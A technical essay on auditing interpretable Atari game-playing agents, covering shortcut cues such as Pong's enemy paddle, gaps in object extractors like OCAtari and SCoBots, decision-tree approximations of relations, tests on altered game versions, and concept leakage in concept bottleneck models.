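In a further experiment, the researchers covered the display with a black rectangle during training and tested the agents on 11 unseen levels. The average reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. So the display did make generalisation worse, but only modestly. Rewards on the unseen levels were still far below 5,000. That figure comes from different levels, so the comparison is not strict, but the display evidently explains only a small part of the gap.

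The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures. These move backwards on the screen as Sonic runs forwards, so they also correlate with progress. The evidence that the agent depends on them is weaker because it comes only from the maps.

Song and colleagues describe the general situation with a formula. The agent observes

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)),

where s is the underlying state of the game. The function f produces the features that mean the same thing on every level, such as the avatar and the monsters. The function g_θ produces features that change with the level θ, such as the background, and h combines the two into a picture. A good concept list would pass on f(s) and drop g_θ(s). *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later used the same framework to describe how agents overfit to decorative features.

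The formula also gives a version of substitution in which the agent uses both cues at once. Song and colleagues work with matrices, but one number per cue is enough to see the point. Let x be the distance the agent ought to move, as the permanent features show it, and let b be a background feature that happens to equal x on the training level. Consider agents that move by

a = αx + (1 − α)b.

On the training level b = x, so a = x for every value of α. All these agents earn the same reward, and a surrogate with only x on its list describes each of them with perfect fidelity. If b = −x on a new level, the agents move by (2α − 1)x. An agent with α = 1 is unaffected, one with α = 0.5 stands still, and one with α = 0.3 moves in the wrong direction.

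In a simplified problem with a single decision, Song and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent from random weights does not find the agent with α = 1, because some dependence on the level-specific features always remains. In experiments with longer control problems, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs, and adding layers to the network reduced it. These problems are much simpler than Atari games, but the results suggest that a short list has a benefit besides readability, because each irrelevant input is one more feature the agent can learn to depend on.

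*Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines how an agent's internal representation contributes to overfitting. It distinguishes over-specific from under-specific representations and constructs examples of overfitting from both, in small mazes and in Pong. The under-specific examples show that removing inputs can go too far.

Removing the background also does not protect against a misleading cue that is itself an object, as Dillies and colleagues note about the enemy's paddle in Pong.

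### What Atari object extractors leave out

OCAtari excludes some features by design and others because the console's memory doesn't contain them in a usable form. The maze in Ms. Pac-Man is missing for the second reason. Delfosse and colleagues write that the memory holds no information about the mazes and that they had not found a suitable way to add them by hand. They note that an agent could learn a static maze anyway. Written as rules, the learned maze would probably appear as many separate thresholds on the player's position, which would be wrong in a different maze.

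OCAtari has a setting called "hud", for heads-up display, that controls whether scores and remaining lives count as objects. The setting is off by default, according to the documentation, but the example that Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues give in the software's repository switches it on. Two people who follow different instructions can therefore get different lists of objects for the same game. Anyone reporting on a readable policy should state which setting they used.

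An agent may get little information from a display even when the display is on the object list. In OCAtari's object mode, the agent receives four numbers for each object, for its horizontal position, vertical position, width and height. The clock in Boxing is on the list, but if it stays in one place, its position does not reveal the time, and its size may not either. OCAtari can attach a value to some objects, such as a score, but the properties that Delfosse and colleagues list for SCoBots do not include this value. At most, an agent might detect that a score has become wider after gaining a digit.

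The oxygen bar in Seaquest shows the submarine's remaining oxygen by its length, and the submarine explodes if the oxygen runs out. An agent can read the oxygen level if it receives the bar's size, but may not be able to if it receives only positions. This could matter because the SCoBots paper is inconsistent about whether size was on the list.

Comparing OCAtari with AtariARI, an older tool that also reads the console's memory, shows how much depends on the choice of tool. The OCAtari paper prints the object lists of both, and the table shows some of the differences.

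| Game | Only on AtariARI's list | Only on OCAtari's list |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | number of ghosts, dots eaten | none |
| Space Invaders | number of invaders | satellite, shields |
| Montezuma's Revenge | room number, room state, level, inventory, monster | barrier, key, rope |
| Seaquest | none | oxygen bar, individual divers |

A pixel agent in Ms. Pac-Man might become more cautious once few dots remain. A surrogate tree that uses AtariARI's list could express this directly. A tree that uses OCAtari's list would have to omit the dots or replace them with something else that changes over the course of a level. If it used the presence of fruit, the reader would see a rule about fruit even though the agent was responding to the dots.

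OCAtari's memory-based extractor also omits visual effects, such as the animation when an enemy appears in Demon Attack. Delfosse and colleagues deliberately leave these out because they do not affect the game. That is a sensible reason to withhold them from an agent, but a pixel agent may still use them. The animation, for example, could be a useful cue that an enemy is appearing.

The list sometimes includes objects that are not visible on the screen. In Demon Attack and Yars' Revenge, the memory holds some objects while they are invisible, so the extractor can report them before they appear. Many games have filters meant to remove these objects. Where some remain, a surrogate could base a rule on an enemy that the pixel agent could not see, and high fidelity would not reveal this mistake either.

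### Testing a particular unlisted feature

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* describes an experiment in which the researchers planted the hidden cue themselves. They added "hint pixels" to the screens of three Atari games and trained agents to predict an expert's moves. Control agents received hint pixels with random values. All agents reached average rewards at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but importance maps showed a clear difference.

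The maps worked here although they had failed in Pong, probably because of where the cue was. A highlighted patch that plays no role in the game is suspicious, but a highlighted enemy paddle is not, because a good player has reason to look at it. Maps are therefore worth trying for scoreboards, timers and backgrounds. A surrogate tree written in terms of objects would have done worse, because the hint pixels would not be on its list of features. Since the agents had learned to copy an expert, the tree would probably contain the expert's sensible rules.

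A more direct test is to change the suspected feature and keep everything else the same. For a scoreboard, one can record a set of game states, replace the digits with digits from another moment, and compare the agent's choices before and after. Real digits are better than a black rectangle, because a rectangle that never appeared in training could change the agent's choices by being unfamiliar. Pixel agents usually receive the last four frames together, so the replacement has to be consistent across all four.

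For a pixel agent, the share of states in which altering the score changes the chosen action measures the agent's dependence on the score. If that share is zero in a large and varied sample, the score probably has little influence in similar states, but the test doesn't measure dependence on the clouds.

For a policy trained on hard concepts, the same test checks whether the implementation matches the design. The derivation implies that the action probabilities must stay the same if the concept values do, so any change indicates a mismatch. The object extractor may have misread the edited screen, in which case the concept values will differ, or some information may be reaching the action selector by another route. If the extractor reads the console's memory, as it does for SCoBots, editing the picture won't affect it, so the tester has to change the score in memory instead. OCAtari's "set_ram"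 function allows this. The tester should then compare the actions before the altered score can influence the rest of the game.

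## Checking for shortcuts that combine several features

A shortcut can use only listed features and still be hard to recognize if it relies on a composite feature, a cue that exists only as a combination of several features or several moments in time. For example, whether the ball is above the player depends on the vertical positions of both.

### One split or forty-nine

If the list of concepts includes the vertical distance between ball and player, a decision tree can express the rule "move up if the ball is above the player" with one split, on whether the distance is greater than zero. If the list has only the two heights, the tree has to approximate the rule.

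Suppose the ball's height b and the player's height p are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 (the bottom) and 1 (the top). On a square with p along the bottom and b up the side, the rule's boundary is the diagonal. A tree that tests one height at a time can only draw horizontal and vertical lines, so it approximates the diagonal with a staircase. It cuts p into k columns of equal width and, within each column, tests whether b is greater than the value of p at the column's midpoint.

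The tree picks the wrong move in the small triangles between the staircase and the diagonal. Each column has two of them, with two sides of length 1/(2k) and an area of 1/(8k²). The total misclassified area is therefore

2k × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k).

An error of 1% needs k = 25 columns. The tree uses 24 splits to separate the columns and another 25 inside them, 49 in total.

| Columns | Splits | States with the wrong move |
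|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 5% |
| 10 | 19 | 2.5% |
| 25 | 49 | 1% |
| 250 | 499 | 0.1% |

Arranging the splits differently would not reduce the error. Each split is a horizontal or vertical line and crosses the diagonal at most once, so 49 splits cut the diagonal into at most 50 pieces. If a piece has width w, the tree picks the same move throughout the square of side w that has the piece as its diagonal. That move is wrong in half of the square, an area of w²/2. The widths add up to 1, so the total error is smallest when there are 50 pieces of equal width, which gives 50 × (1/50)²/2 = 1%.

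The error is larger if the player stays close to the ball, as a good player does. Suppose the ball is equally likely to be anywhere up to 0.1 above or below the player. If we ignore the edges of the court, the same 25 columns give the wrong move in 5% of states, and getting back to 1% takes 125 columns and 249 splits.

Yet a coarse staircase may be good enough to play Pong. Delfosse and colleagues give the game a vertical range of 156 pixels and a paddle height of 16. Dividing that range into ten columns makes each 15.6 pixels wide, so the tree misjudges the boundary by at most 7.8 pixels, slightly less than half a paddle. A tree with 19 splits could therefore return most balls, and its score would give no reason to look for a missing relation.

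### Reading a staircase

In the 25-column tree, one rule is "if the player is between 0.48 and 0.52 and the ball is above 0.50, move up". The next column has a similar rule with 0.52, 0.56 and 0.54. The tree has 50 such rules, and each path through it contains up to six comparisons with fixed heights. A reader might naturally conclude that the agent has a special habit for the middle of the court.

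If the enemy's paddle replaces the ball, the tree encodes the Pong shortcut. The rule becomes "if the player is between 0.48 and 0.52 and the enemy is above 0.50, move up", which could look like a sensible way to defend against an opponent in the upper half. The rule is suspicious because the agent is lining up with the enemy. Counting how often each feature appears would show that the enemy matters, but wouldn't reveal this alignment.

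A reader can look for the relation in a plot by holding the other features fixed, colouring each combination of the two heights by the move the tree outputs, and checking for steps along a diagonal. This works only if the reader plots the right pair of features. Pong has three moving objects, each with two current coordinates and two from the previous step, which makes 12 features and 66 possible pairs. Even with the right pair, other splits in the tree may break up the pattern.

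A tree needs even more splits to approximate a rule that combines three features. Suppose a skier should steer right when left of the midpoint between two flags, and all three horizontal positions are independent and uniform. A tree can divide the flags' positions into a k-by-k grid and use one threshold for the skier's position in each cell, which gives an error of 1/(6k). Reducing the error to 1% then takes 17 × 17 = 289 cells and 577 splits.

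SCoBots' list includes the midpoint between two objects, and the guided Skiing agents keep it. But in the paper's formal definition, a relation function takes objects as input, so it can compute the distance between the skier and a flag but not between the skier and a computed midpoint. Unless someone adds a function for that comparison, the tree still has to compare the skier's position with the midpoint using a staircase of splits. Similarly, a list with Euclidean distance but no signed distance along each axis wouldn't provide the one-split Pong rule, because straight-line distance is the same whether the ball is above or below the paddle.

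### Networks rebuild missing relations

Delfosse and colleagues compared scores with and without the relation extractor in nine Atari games, both for the decision trees and for neural networks that choose actions from the same concepts. Without relations, the trees got worse in six games, while the networks got noticeably worse only in Seaquest.

They attribute the difference to the network's ability to recompute relations internally. The first layer of a network takes weighted sums of its inputs, so a single unit with weight +1 on the ball's height and −1 on the player's computes b − p exactly, while the tree could only approximate it with 49 splits.

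The trees imitate networks, and in at least five of the six games a network without listed relations played about as well as before, so the trees' losses in those games probably came from converting the networks into trees. Delfosse and colleagues cite a proof that networks of this type are equivalent to decision trees to support that conversion. The proof needs nodes that test weighted sums, which are harder to read. It can't apply to trees that test one feature per node, because no finite tree of that kind can represent the diagonal exactly.

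The Seaquest result is puzzling because the paper's table of pruned concepts shows no relations for the guided agents, so there should have been nothing to remove. Perhaps the comparison used a longer list for that game, or the table contains a mistake. The exact counts also come from only three training runs per game, but the contrast between trees and networks is what we would expect from the geometry.

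A network that takes named concepts as inputs can use any combination of their values that it has the capacity to compute. The list of inputs therefore limits which values the network can use, but not how it combines them.

Consider three invented networks with a single unit that moves the player up when its weighted sum is positive.

| Network | Player's height | Enemy's height | Ball's height |
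|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the ball | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows the enemy | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixes the two | −1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With one unit, a reader can see the difference at once, but SCoBots' networks have two layers of 64 units. With Pong's 12 position values as inputs, they have 768 weights into the first layer and 4,096 between the layers, not counting the output weights. A reader who measures each input's importance may learn only that all three heights matter, which is about as much as the importance maps showed for the pixel agents.

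Leaving relations off the list also removes a way to correct the agent. Delfosse and colleagues build their extra rewards as weighted sums of listed concepts, so a designer can penalise an undesirable distance by giving it a negative weight. If the distance exists only inside the network, or as 49 scattered thresholds in a tree, the designer must first add a function for it. If the designer drops the relations and then deploys the network because it plays better than its tree, the tree is again only a surrogate for the network.

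### Cues spread over time

SCoBots' concepts use information from only two moments, because even speed and velocity are calculated from an object's current and previous positions. They can show whether a ball is rising but not whether it is slowing down.

Suppose one ball was at heights 100, 103 and 106 in the last three steps, while another was at 98, 103 and 106. The first moves steadily and the second is slowing down, but both have a current height of 106, a previous height of 103 and a velocity of 3. A policy that receives only hard concepts like these must treat the two balls alike. A pixel agent that sees four frames can tell them apart, but a surrogate that uses SCoBots' list could not directly represent behavior that depends on the difference.

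Combining features from the current and previous moments raises the same problem as other missing relations. The guided agents for Bowling keep the previous positions but have neither speed nor velocity, so a tree has to recover movement by comparing two positions. This can be harder than comparing the ball with the player, because successive positions are close together. For example, if a hypothetical ball always moved 4 pixels up or down within a range of 156 pixels, a staircase with ten columns would get its direction wrong in about 24% of states, compared with 2.5% when comparing two independent heights.

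Freeway contains a real cue of this kind. When Dillies and colleagues extracted the game's rules from its memory, they found counters that move some cars only every third or fourth frame. SCoBots choose an action once every five frames. In that time, a car of either type moves once or twice, so both can show the same velocity in a given step even though one is a third faster on average. An agent can tell them apart by using a longer history or by learning which lane is fast. A tree that relies on the lane tests the car's position or which car it is, and a reader may not realise that the rule is about speed.

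An agent without memory can also store information about the past in the game itself. Suppose a boxing agent retreats to the left edge after landing a punch, then waits for as long as it is near the edge. Its rules for waiting use only its position, but its position depends on whether it recently landed a punch. The shortcut, if there is one, involves both the rule that sends the agent to the edge and the rule that keeps it there. A reader would have to follow the policy over many steps to find it, because no single path through the tree contains the sequence.

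### Equally good trees that name different causes

A reader may overestimate how much a short, clear rule means. If two listed features are nearly interchangeable, like the vertical positions of the ball and the enemy's paddle in Pong, another tree could have fitted the data equally well.

Suppose an agent lines up with the enemy, and lining up with the ball would give the same move in 98% of states. Near the top of a tree, a node receives thousands of training states, enough to identify the correct feature. Further down, a node may receive only 50. If the states are independent, the probability that the two features agree on all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. When they do, the data can't distinguish them, and the choice may depend on column order or a random seed.

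Two runs of the same fitting procedure can therefore produce one tree that follows the enemy in many branches and another that mostly follows the ball. They would score about the same in ordinary play, so picking the tree with the best score won't reliably separate them.

Even when a tree chooses the agent's moves, retraining with the same code may produce a tree with different rules. An auditor should read the exact tree that will run, and read the new one after any retraining. Fitting several trees with different seeds is a further check that takes little extra work. If some trees use the enemy where others use the ball, the auditor should treat the two as one group of possible causes until a test distinguishes their effects.

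The list also includes previous positions, which adds more near-duplicates. Delfosse and colleagues note that the enemy follows the ball with a small delay, so the enemy's current height may match the ball's previous height even better than the ball's current height. A tree therefore has at least three similar numbers to choose from.

Dillies and colleagues also suggest having a language model pick the most sensible equation when there are mix-ups like COMET's in Pong. This may work well for reconstructing a game, because a programmer wrote its rules to make sense. It could be harmful for auditing an agent, because the language model could pick "follow the ball", which is the more sensible explanation of Pong play but is wrong for an agent that uses the shortcut.

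### Testing object-centric agents on changed games

Blüml and colleagues ran the largest test of whether object-centric agents avoid shortcuts. They tested agents on 17 Atari games with one to four variations each. The paper's main text mentions 30 variations, but the appendix lists 32. Each agent played 30 episodes of every version, ten for each of three random seeds, without training on the variations.

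A drop in an agent's score is weak evidence of a shortcut if the variation is harder than the original. The researchers therefore recruited people to play 15 of the games and one variation of each. Each participant practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and the variation for another 15. The paper variously reports 128, 134 and 160 participants, with at least eight per game. People did better on the variation than on the original in 13 games, slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man.

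To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues compute the relative change

[(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|,

where M is the agent's score in the original game, R is the score of random play, and the primes mark the variation. A value of −100% means that the agent has lost its whole advantage over random play.

SCoBots' decision trees had the smallest overall drop of all the agents, at 20%. On the 15 variations that people also played, their drop stayed under 30% in nine games. But all the object-centric agents, including the trees, had large drops on most gameplay changes. The appendix appears to give the trees the scores below, which are listed with those of people and of pixel agents trained by the same algorithm. The percentages are calculated from the formula.

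| Game | Change | SCoBots trees | Relative change (trees) | Pixel agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | "Obelix" version | 883 → 4,000 | +192% | 8,588 → 5,594 | 1,358 → 20,384 |
| Bank Heist | two police cars give chase | 720 → 108 | −85% | 1,062 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
| Boxing | player coloured red | 51 → 51 | +1% | 99 → −1 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout | paddle and ball coloured red | 21 → 21 | +2% | 391 → 4 | 8 → 10 |
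| Freeway | all cars stopped | 30 → 41 | +35% | 31 → 8 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite | ice floes aligned and still | 1,931 → 70 | −97% | 301 → 9 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | different maze | 3,620 → 90 | −103% | 7,225 → 357 | 997 → 674 |
| Space Invaders | shields moved 3 pixels | 335 → 266 | −29% | 1,406 → 1,158 | 238 → 287 |

The nine games with small drops are weaker evidence of good reasoning than they look. Any agent that gets positions from memory and doesn't use colour would be expected to get similar results in Boxing and Breakout. In Freeway with stopped cars, an agent could do well by holding the joystick up, provided no car is in its way. The trees also have low scores in several games before any variation. In Breakout they score 21 points, more than the participants' 8 but far below the pixel agents' 391, so they may never have learned the more delicate skills that a variation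 could disrupt.

The 20% figure also obscures a lot of variation because it comes from interquartile means, which discard the highest and lowest quarters of the results. A few complete collapses would hardly affect it. The paper doesn't make clear whether 20% is relative to the trees' original score or a difference in human-normalised scores. If it is a difference, a low original score has less room to fall.

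Agents can also have smaller drops without a readable list. Blüml and colleagues also tested IMPALA, a pixel agent with a larger network and a different training method. Against Pong's frozen enemy, it scored 6, down from 9, while the pixel agents in the table fell from 18 to −15. Agents that saw screens with the background masked out scored 12 against the frozen enemy, down from 18 or 19. But IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

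### Hidden combination or failed threshold?

When a tree's score drops sharply, the cause might be a composite shortcut that its rules don't show. The agent may have learned to rely on the relation between two objects that usually move together, which the tree spreads over many nodes. Or the tree may have learned a reasonable rule whose thresholds stop working outside the range of its training states.

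The clearest collapse in the table is in Frostbite, where people's scores rose more than fivefold while the trees' fell almost to zero. The player jumps between floating blocks of ice, which the variation lines up and holds still. As an invented example, suppose the blocks moved at 1 to 4 pixels per step in training, and the tree learned to wait if a block moved slower than 2.5 because slow blocks take longer to arrive. A stationary block has a speed of 0, so the agent would wait forever. The scores are equally consistent with the agent timing its jumps by the gap between two rows of blocks, which changes in training but not in the variation.

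Ms. Pac-Man looks more like a threshold failure. The trees scored exactly 90 in each of the three new mazes, with no spread in the reported interval, as if they made the same few moves every time and got stuck. A tree that had learned the old maze as a set of fixed positions would behave this way. In Bank Heist, the variation may be harder for the trees because it adds constant pursuit, and people didn't improve either. Space Invaders is inconclusive because the intervals for the two scores overlap. Based on these figures, failed thresholds seem the more likely explanation for the worst drops, but nobody has published a test that would settle the question.

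The two explanations can also be true of the same tree. In the 25-column staircase, the last column tests whether the ball is above 0.98. If a new version of the game extends the court to 1.5, the tree moves up whenever both ball and player are above 1, even if the ball is below the player. A single split on the listed distance would still give the right move. So a missing relation can make a good rule fail outside its training range, even if the tree uses no shortcut.

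An auditor can start by recording the concept values at which the agent goes wrong. If a value that the tree tests is outside its training range, a threshold is the first thing to check. If every value is within its usual range but the combination is new, it is more likely that the agent relied on a relation between concepts that no longer holds. When the enemy in Pong is frozen, for example, the heights of the ball and the enemy are each ordinary, and only the gap between them is unusual.

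Making the change gradually also helps. In Frostbite, the tester could slow the blocks in small steps instead of stopping them at once. If a threshold causes the failure, performance should stay steady until the speed crosses a number that appears in the tree, then drop suddenly. To test whether the policy depends on two rows moving together, the tester could keep every speed within its training range and vary only the timing between the rows. A drop in performance would then suggest that the policy relies on the combination.

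The network that the tree imitates should also play the variation. If the network plays well and the tree doesn't, the problem comes from converting the network into a tree, and adding a relation to the list of concepts or training the tree on more varied states may fix it. If both play badly, they may share a shortcut, or neither may have learned what to do in such states. Training a new network on games where the two suspected features vary independently would then show whether the same concepts can support a better policy.

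## Checking whether a named concept carries hidden information

When a policy gets its concepts from the console's memory, a value labelled "ball height" contains only the ball's height. The labels are less reliable when a neural network estimates the concepts from the screen. For example, a score labelled "ball above player" may also vary with the position of the enemy's paddle. A policy that uses this score can then respond to the enemy through a rule that mentions only the ball and the player. Researchers call this concept leakage.

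### Why a score contains more than yes or no

For a yes-or-no concept, the extractor usually computes a number z from the picture and converts it to a score between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The score is 0.5 at the boundary between yes and no, and approaches 0 or 1 further from it. A hard concept gives the policy only the score rounded to 0 or 1, while a soft concept gives it the score itself, so anything in the picture that changes the distance from the boundary can also change the policy's decision.

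*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how a concept's score can carry hidden information, using four clusters of points at heights of about −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is whether a point belongs to the upper two clusters. The clusters' labels, from bottom to top, are 0, 1, 0 and 1, so knowing the concept doesn't help to predict the label. But the two clusters on each side lie at different distances from the boundary, so the extractor's score distinguishes all four. Although the extractor wasn't trained to pass on the label, a classifier that received its score predicted the label with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 49.5% for one that received the score rounded to yes or no.

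### Odd and even digits without the digits

The best-known demonstration is in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021). The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even using only two concepts, whether the digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test pictures, so the true answer to both questions was always no. A model that used the true answers could therefore only guess, and would be right half the time.

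One network was first trained to predict the two concepts and then fixed. A second network, trained to predict odd or even from the first network's two scores, reached 69% accuracy.

The scores varied even though the answers didn't, because some digits look more like a 4 than others. Mahinpei and colleagues found that both scores were correlated (−0.72 and −0.67) with the direction along which the pictures differ most. A picture's position along that direction is enough to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy. Someone reading the second network's rules would see "is a 4" helping to decide whether a digit is odd or even, although none of the pictures shows a 4.

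An agent could have the same problem. Suppose its list of concepts includes "ghost nearby" and it plays a level without ghosts. The score for that concept might stay below 0.1 throughout but still vary with the layout of the screen, and a policy could use that variation to choose actions.

A second experiment used synthetic data with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts. A model given the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. The extractor got 13% of the concepts wrong, yet a model given its outputs reached 95.9%, close to the 99.3% of one given the original features. When the researchers put the outputs through a sigmoid, accuracy fell to 89.5%. Leakage therefore depends on details of the extractor as well as on the list of concepts, so two agents with identical lists may leak different amounts.

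### Why training everything together makes it worse

In the digit experiment, the extractor was already fixed when the second network started to learn, so leakage was a by-product. In joint training, the extractor and the decision-maker learn together by minimising a single quantity:

total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss.

The concept loss measures how far the scores are from the true answers, and λ sets the weight of this loss. The task loss now also adjusts the extractor, which can reduce the task loss by passing on any information that helps with the task.

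A concept score can carry hidden information with little increase in the training loss. In an invented example, an extractor gives every true yes a score of 0.99, then starts lowering the score to 0.97 whenever the enemy is low. If the enemy is low in half of these frames, their average concept loss (the negative natural logarithm of the score) rises from 0.010 to 0.020. With λ = 0.1, this adds only 0.001 to the total loss, so the total still falls if knowing the enemy's position lowers the task loss by more than that. Concept accuracy would not reveal the change because all the rounded answers stay correct, but a decision tree could recover the enemy's position with a split at 0.98.

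The incentive is especially strong when the list lacks something the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and asked whether at least two were positive. The concepts were the signs of the first two numbers. If these signs agree, they settle the answer, and if they differ, the third number decides. True concepts can therefore give at most 75% accuracy. (The paper puts the ceiling at about 83%, but its own model trained on true concepts reached 75%.)

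The jointly trained models exceeded 90% whenever λ was 0.1 or less. Each of the two concept scores had come to partly predict the sign of the third number. Either score alone ranked a random positive case above a random negative one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) show how changing λ affects models that identify handwritten digits from concepts such as length and thickness, each sorted into small, medium and large.

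| Training | Digits identified correctly | Concepts predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 83.2% | 83.4% |
| Joint, λ = 1 | 67.3% | 87.9% |
| Joint, λ = 100 | 50.7% | 90.6% |
| Separate, hard concepts | 47.2% | 89.9% |

With a low λ, the model is better at identifying digits but worse at predicting the concepts it is meant to identify them from. Choosing λ by task accuracy alone would therefore select the model with the most leakage in the table.

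For an agent, reward replaces the task loss. Training an agent on reward and a concept loss together likewise favors storing useful cues in its concept scores, including any shortcut that works during training.

### What rounding removes

Rounding removes the difference between 0.99 and 0.97. Lockhart and colleagues say that rounding prevents leakage completely. Their version of the digit experiment supports this, with an accuracy of 67.3% for soft concepts and 50.5% for hard ones. However, Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that leakage may always be a problem with extractors of this kind, whether the concepts are soft or hard.

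Their evidence is an experiment with meaningless concepts. They drew random boundaries through the space of digit images and defined each concept by which side of a boundary an image fell on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, using only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
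| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The hard concepts were useful because many yes-or-no answers together identify a picture quite precisely. This is more like the composite features a network can build from listed values than leakage, since no single answer contains more information than it should. Still, it is a reason to distrust a long list of hard concepts when nobody can explain why the policy needs them.

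A more direct exception occurs when the extractor makes systematic mistakes. Suppose the ball and the player are almost level in 10% of frames, and in these frames the extractor answers yes to "ball above player" if the enemy is high and no if it is low. Half of these answers are right by chance, so the concept is 95% accurate if the extractor is right in all other frames. Yet in the near-level frames, the hard answer encodes only whether the enemy is high or low. A hard bottleneck blocks unlisted features only once the extractor's answers are given, and it doesn't ensure that those answers are correct.

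### Putting a number on it

Ragkousis and Parbhoo define leakage as the information about the label y in the predicted concepts ĉ that is missing from the true concepts c:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Here H(y | c) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, that remains once we know the true concepts. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once we also know the predicted scores.

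The same formula can measure what a score contains about any other feature, such as the enemy's position. Take an invented extractor for "ball above player" that always rounds to the right answer:

| Ball above player | Enemy's paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| yes | high | 0.9 |
| yes | low | 0.7 |
| no | high | 0.3 |
| no | low | 0.1 |

A tree that splits at 0.8 separates the two kinds of yes, and a split at 0.2 separates the two kinds of no. If the enemy is equally likely to be high or low whatever the true answer, its position is uncertain by one bit before the score is known and by nothing afterwards. The score leaks

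I(enemy; ĉ | c) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

If the extractor used this coding only for yes and gave every no a score of 0.1, the leak would be half a bit, assuming both answers are equally common. The leak is also smaller when the enemy tends to follow the ball. If the enemy is high in 90% of the yes frames and low in 90% of the no frames, the true answer already reveals most of the enemy's position, and the score adds 0.47 bits.

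The mistakes in near-level frames leak only about 0.05 bits per frame if the enemy's position is evenly split. The average leak over all frames can therefore look negligible even when the leak determines the answer in one kind of situation.

Another measure compares accuracies. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best possible accuracy from true concepts, 0).

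Λ is 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points in the first digit experiment, and at least 15 points for the smaller values of λ in the experiment with the three numbers. The best possible accuracy is easy to calculate in examples like these, but researchers usually have to estimate it.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) use a related score for models with many concepts. They rank the concepts from least to most correlated with the label. They then train one simple classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and another on their predicted values, and record how much better the second one does. They repeat this with more and more concepts and average the gaps. If the predicted values of nearly irrelevant concepts predict the label well, they probably contain information beyond the concepts themselves.

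### Measuring leakage in an agent's actions

None of these measures would reliably find a shortcut like the one in Pong. If the label is the best move, and the positions of the ball and the player determine it, then H(y | c) is zero. The scores can't add any information about the label, so the formula gives zero even if the scores reveal exactly where the enemy is. Λ also misses the shortcut, because an agent that follows the enemy earns about as many points in ordinary play as one that follows the ball, so there is no surplus to detect.

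For agents, it makes more sense to ask about the action a that the policy chose:

I(a; ĉ | c) = H(a | c) − H(a | ĉ, c).

This is a restatement of Ragkousis and Parbhoo's definition, with the action in place of the label. It measures how much the scores affect the agent's choices beyond what the true concepts would predict. Three invented policies could use the scores in the table above:

| Policy | Moves up if the score is | I(a; ĉ \| c) |
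|---|---|---|
| Follows the ball | above 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Follows the enemy | above 0.8, or between 0.2 and 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Moves up only if ball and enemy are both high enough | above 0.8 | 0.5 bits |

The score contains one bit about the enemy in every row, but the first policy does not use it. A leak in the extractor becomes a shortcut only if the policy uses the leaked information.

These figures assume that the enemy's position is independent of the ball's. If following the enemy and following the ball give the same move in 98% of frames, as in the invented court used earlier, the leakage measured for the second policy drops to 0.14 bits. If the enemy is frozen so that the moves agree only half the time, the leakage returns to 1 bit. An auditor should therefore measure leakage in changed versions of the game as well as the original.

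The restated measure also has a flaw that the original lacks. Suppose a hard extractor is wrong at random in 5% of frames and the policy follows its answer. The actions then differ from what the true concept would predict in those frames, which gives 0.29 bits even though the answers contain nothing about the enemy. Random mistakes don't cause this problem when the formula uses labels, because the correct label doesn't depend on the extractor's mistakes.

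An auditor who suspects that the policy uses a particular feature U, such as the enemy's position, can compute I(a; U | c), the mutual information between the action a and U given the true concepts c. This is zero for random mistakes and positive if the action varies with the enemy's position while the true concepts stay the same. If the policy's only input is the concept scores, it can't exceed the information the scores carry about U given c. The auditor has to think of U before running this test, so it can miss features nobody suspects.

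### Where agents are exposed

Leakage is a small risk in SCoBots because a fixed program computes their concepts from the game's memory, and training on the reward can't change them. The risk is much greater for an agent that learns its concepts from pixels, particularly if it learns them together with the policy.

Delfosse and colleagues also tested SCoBots with imperfect object extraction, using 5% missed detections and 3-pixel noise in the positions. This is a good test of whether a policy still works with a poor extractor, but it doesn't test for leakage, because the errors were random and so carried no information about the rest of the screen. A test for leakage would need errors that depend on something other than what the concept names.

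For example, suppose the extractor loses the ball in 10% of frames when the enemy is high and never when it is low. If the enemy is high half the time, the overall error rate is still 5%. But a missing ball means that the enemy is high, and a policy could learn to respond to that. Tests of an extractor should therefore check whether its errors are related to other objects, as well as how many it makes.

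There is much less evidence about leakage in trained agents than in classifiers. At least one study, Grupen's dissertation on teams of agents, has an appendix on concept leakage in its concept bottleneck policies. The experiments with digits and random boundaries all come from classification, where each picture has a correct label and one decision doesn't affect the next picture. They show that leakage happens and how, but their percentages can't be used to estimate how much a typical agent leaks.

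### Inspecting a trained agent

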